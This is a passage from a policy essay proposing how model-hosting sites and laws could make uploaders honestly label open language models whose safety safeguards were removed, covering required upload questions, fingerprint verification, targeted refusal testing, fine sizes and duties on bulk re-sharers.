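A law that only told people to add a label would probably be ignored in the same way. Hosts could instead block an upload until the uploader answered a question about safeguards, using the standard answers proposed earlier: deliberately removed, weakened, unchanged or not tested. Someone who had deliberately removed the safeguards could then no longer say nothing or claim to have forgotten, and would have to tell the truth or lie. Answering "not tested" would also be a lie.

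Many people who would leave an optional field blank would probably answer a required question truthfully, especially if they already advertise their models as uncensored, but nobody has measured how many. The question would do little to stop someone who wanted to pass off a model with its safeguards removed as an ordinary one.

Hosts can protect the shop from that person without detecting stripped models, by marking the copies they have verified as unmodified. To verify a copy, they check that its digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published. Developers could also publish their own compressed versions, so that people with cheap machines could use a verified copy. The shop could then choose a verified model and treat any other as untested.

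### Random checks and complaints

Hosts would still need to check some of the answers, but checking models at random would waste most of the effort. In the example, about 0.43% of models are stripped, so 10,000 random checks would cover only about 43 stripped models.

The host would do better to concentrate its tests on widely downloaded modified language models whose uploaders answered "unchanged". At Messenger's speed, refusal tests on 10,000 small models would take one processor about three weeks. The host should also test a few obscure models at random, so that nobody can be certain of escaping a check.

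The host would learn of other cases through complaints. If the shop discovered that its model had helped a customer with something illegal, it could send the host the request and the reply, and the host could repeat the test on the same file. People who chose a model because it never refuses have no reason to report it. Complaints would therefore mostly concern models that had misled somebody, where a missing label does the most harm.

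### How large the fine would have to be

For a fine to deter someone who weighs the costs, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed what that person gains by staying silent:

fine > gain from silence ÷ chance of being caught

If the authorities catch 2% of breaches, the fine must be more than fifty times the gain to make breaches unprofitable on average. An uploader who gains $1,000 by leaving off the label would need to be fined more than $50,000.

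Many uploaders could not pay a fine that large. Someone with $10,000 in savings and a 2% chance of being caught faces an expected loss of at most $200, however large the fine. Reserving the largest fines for people who knowingly gave a false answer would spare the hospital from worrying about an honest mistake.

Better checks would help more than bigger fines. If targeted testing raised the chance of being caught from 2% to 20%, a fine of just over five times the gain would be enough to deter violations. The chance is probably already higher for popular accounts, because more people use and examine their models. Even if the average is 2%, the chance could therefore be much higher for the accounts that supply most downloads.

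The protections for honest labels proposed earlier would also help, because they reduce the gain from not labelling. If they cut that gain from $1,000 to $100, a fine of just over $5,000 would be enough to deter this, even with a 2% chance of being caught.

Hosts can penalise uploaders even if they are anonymous or live abroad. They can suspend an account or remove its models from search results for a time. This would matter to someone who had spent years building a following or who takes paid commissions, but not to someone with a throwaway account.

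### Duties on the largest re-sharers

The law could require more of the few accounts that repackage models in bulk. Of the three largest in 10a Labs' data, one disappeared, and the other two together made 40% of all the compressed copies.

The largest re-sharer can hardly claim not to know that it handles uncensored models, since 10a Labs estimates that they make up about 80% of its output. For the other account the estimate is 6%, so a duty to test everything would mostly mean testing harmless files. A rule could reasonably require both accounts to copy every existing label, ask the modifier when a label is missing, and run a refusal test on any copy that becomes popular. B, who has uploaded a single model, would only have to keep A's label.

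If A had lied on the label, the re-sharers would at first copy the false label. But a test on one popular copy could expose the lie, and the host could then use the lineage records to correct the labels on the other copies on its platform.

Copies on other platforms would be harder to correct. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,826 of the uncensored models it studied on at least one of five other hosting sites, whose pages credited Hugging Face as the source. An accurate label stored inside the model file could reach those sites with the model, even where no law required one.
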